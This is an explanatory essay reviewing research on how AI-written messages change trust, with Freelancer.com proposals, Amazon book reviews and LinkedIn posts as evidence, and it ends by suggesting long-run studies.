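loss = probability the reader assigns to AI × 1.33

The loss is 0.26 at the 19.4% that readers inferred. Extrapolating to 50% gives a loss of 0.67, which would lower the average impression of an unaided writer from 0.39 to about −0.28. Nobody has observed readers that suspicious of everyday messages, and the calculation assumes that they would mind AI as much as they do now.

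People may well mind AI writing less as it becomes common. If the gap between known AI users and known unaided writers halved, the loss at 50% suspicion would be 0.33. The gap would have to shrink to about 0.52 to keep the loss at 0.26. So unaided writers are worse off whenever suspicion grows faster than tolerance of AI writing.

People who secretly use a chatbot benefit from the same uncertainty. If readers think there is a 50% chance that a message came from AI, their impression of a secret user is also about −0.28, much better than the −0.94 for a known user. If half of all messages actually came from chatbots, unaided writers would lose exactly as much as secret users gained.

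### Cover letters on a freelance site

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The jobs were posted between January 2021 and July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. Unlike experiments with imagined messages, these data can show how people adapt when AI writing spreads through a real market.

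The researchers had a language model grade about 1.6 million of the proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job and understood its purpose. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18, with signs of tailoring to the job counting double. A proposal almost identical to another by the same person got no credit for tailoring. They also used click records to estimate how long applicants spent reading the post and writing. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half, but those who took longer tended to write better-tailored proposals.

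Galdin and Silbert measured how much employers valued a better proposal by calculating the price cut that would improve an applicant's chances by the same amount. They did the same for the site's reputation score, which is based mainly on past work and reviews. "Better" in the table means one standard deviation higher.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
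| Price cut equivalent to a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut equivalent to a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of proposal score, among those hired | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Proposals improved on average, but employers rightly gave them less weight, since a good proposal no longer predicted good work. Costly signaling theory predicts much the same for an apology that takes a minute to produce.

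AI made the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments seem more alike, but proposal scores on Freelancer.com varied more after ChatGPT than before, so sameness doesn't explain why employers there lost interest. The differences in score no longer reflected effort. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.88 points, and applicants who spent longer on them tended to score lower.

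Other things changed over the same years. The average job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29, so employers may have read each one less carefully. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of AI. It used 5.8 million applications from the months around April 2023, when Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a proposal in one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The study measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a proposal matched those in the job post.

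After the AI writing tool launched, the link between tailoring a proposal and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers therefore discounted well-tailored proposals even from people who hadn't used the tool. Some of those people may have used ChatGPT instead, so the 36% probably doesn't measure only the harm to unaided writers. But it is the best evidence from real decisions that other people's AI use harms them.

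Cui and colleagues also found that the link weakened by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before and by 28.5% among those who hadn't. Both groups were spending their own money on similar jobs, which suggests that experience, and not only high stakes, helps explain why teachers and recruiters seem more watchful than friends. But the experienced employers had relied more on tailoring to begin with, so they also had more to unlearn.

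Effort may still have helped. Most people sent the tool's drafts with little or no editing. When someone spent one standard deviation longer than usual on a draft, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, or about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted proposals. Employers may have noticed the improvements, or people may have put more effort into applying for jobs that already suited them.

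### Book reviews and LinkedIn posts

Book reviewers sometimes say openly that they suspect AI writing, which employers on Freelancer.com never had to do. A few of the accusations in Dibia's sample of critical Amazon reviews were certainly wrong. Two reviewers complained of AI writing in books published in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT existed. Dibia classified 36 accusations by the evidence reviewers gave, and seven included no evidence.

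The accusations didn't seem to hurt the books' bestseller rankings. Accused books had a median rank of 5.5, against 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of the critical reviews in the sample said or implied that AI had written it. But Dibia took every book from near the top of a bestseller list, so if suspicion had ruined a book's sales, that book wouldn't have been in the study.

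Reviewers who suspected AI also complained much more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation, so some of them may have disliked the book before they suspected AI. An author who wrote a dull book without AI could now face accusations of using it as well as complaints that the book is dull.

AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn usually have no label. Wu and colleagues scored posts from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited them, then compared each post with others by the same author. Posts that scored 0.1 higher got 1.5% more reactions and comments. Greater length accounted for about 60% of the difference and having fewer links for another 34%. When the researchers held these and eight other features constant, the AI score made no detectable difference to total engagement. Readers apparently responded to what was in the posts rather than to how much AI had helped write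 them.

The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those who increased their use of AI got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of the period than in the first, and those who reduced it got 6.4% less. Neither comparison proves that AI was the cause. Someone with a new business to promote might start using AI and also work harder to get noticed. Engagement also doesn't measure trust, since people can congratulate a colleague on a promotion without believing what the post says about it.

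### Will people come to distrust everyone?

Lee's article contains versions of three common predictions. The first is that people will doubt personal writing in general, even when its author used no AI. The second is that AI help will become as unremarkable as a spellchecker. The third is that people will look for sincerity elsewhere, such as in phone calls, meetings and memories that only the writer and reader share. More than one could happen at once.

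The main evidence for general distrust is that suspicion spread in Cao and Li's experiments and that employers gave less weight to proposals written without the site's tool. But the employers' behaviour is also evidence against it, because Cui and colleagues found no change in how many applicants employers contacted or hired overall, or in what they paid. The employers relied less on one kind of text but, as far as anyone can tell, did not lose trust in freelancers.

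Tom might do the same, and decide that a well-written apology no longer means much while still trusting Maya as much as before. People seem more likely to distrust strangers, and fraud gives them a separate reason to do so.

So far there is little sign of general distrust outside hiring. Zhu and Molnar found none in either of their experiments, and fewer than one in twenty of Dibia's critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

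### Will AI help become normal?

The replicant effect gives some support to the idea that people will accept AI writing once it is normal, because the distrust disappeared when people no longer thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. The LinkedIn results are also compatible with this idea, but readers would respond to the posts in the same way if they hadn't noticed the AI, and most of the evidence suggests that people often don't. In Zhu and Molnar's research, the people who used AI most were only slightly more forgiving of others' use than everyone else was, although the idea implies that they should have been the first to accept it.

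Acceptance of AI help also wouldn't make easy writing better evidence. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing to persuade, where AI can destroy the writing's value as evidence because everyone wants to look good, from writing to inform, which AI can help people do better. Nobody has much reason to care whether a chatbot worded Maya's message about which train she is on. But her apology is meant to persuade Tom that she is sorry, so he could find AI help normal and still want some other sign of it.

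### Will people rely on other signals?

This prediction has the best support, at least in hiring. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the value of a good reputation on Freelancer.com rose by about two-thirds. Cui and colleagues found that the link between an applicant's reputation and hearing back from the employer strengthened by 22% in the months after the one-click tool appeared.

Checking a reputation score is different from talking to someone, however, and none of these studies measured whether people made more calls, met more often or referred more to shared memories. The closest evidence suggests that they didn't. Employers on Freelancer.com can chat privately with applicants before choosing one, but they didn't start chats more often after the tool appeared. They seem to have checked people's records instead of talking to more of them. But the data cover only five months after the launch,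 and the chats were in writing, so applicants could presumably use AI there too.

Relying on reputation is hard on newcomers, who don't have one. Reputation may also be a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimated that the applicant characteristics they could observe, including reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. In their simulation of a market where proposals revealed nothing about applicants, employers hired the most able fifth 19% less often than before ChatGPT, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers had little besides price to judge by.

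Average wages in the simulation fell by 5%, while employers were about as well off as before because they paid less for weaker work. The actual market hadn't changed as much by 2024, when employers still gave proposals some weight.

Among friends, a shared past is the closest thing to a reputation, and Maya has one with Tom that a new colleague doesn't. If personal life follows the same pattern as hiring, AI writing will do little harm to old friendships, but new ones will form more slowly. This is a guess, but it fits the experiments better than the idea that people will all stop believing each other.

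Some of the replacements may not last. An agent that can search Maya's inbox can already mention a shared memory, which leaves meetings and other things she can't easily delegate. These take more time than writing a letter did, and they would be hardest for people who live far apart, have caring duties or find conversation difficult.

### Long-run data that nobody has

All of this evidence covers short periods. The two studies of Freelancer.com end in September 2023 and July 2024, before many of today's tools existed. The LinkedIn posts span nine months. Zhu and Molnar ran their experiments seven months apart but used different messages, so comparing their results can't establish a trend.

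Researchers could track suspicion of AI use fairly cheaply by showing the same unlabelled apology to a new sample of people every year. They could also tell some participants that the sender had used AI and others that the sender hadn't, to see whether people were starting to mind it less. Together, the results would show whether unaided writers were losing more or less trust to suspicion over time.

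Friendships would be harder to study. Researchers would need to follow pairs of friends for months or years, with their consent, and record how often the friends wrote, called and met as one or both began to use AI. They would also need to ask what happened after one friend found out about the other's AI use, since the experiments measure only the first reaction.

The effect on newcomers should be the easiest to check. Freelancer.com and its competitors already record who applied for their first job, who got it and how well they did, and they should have collected several more years of data since these studies ended.
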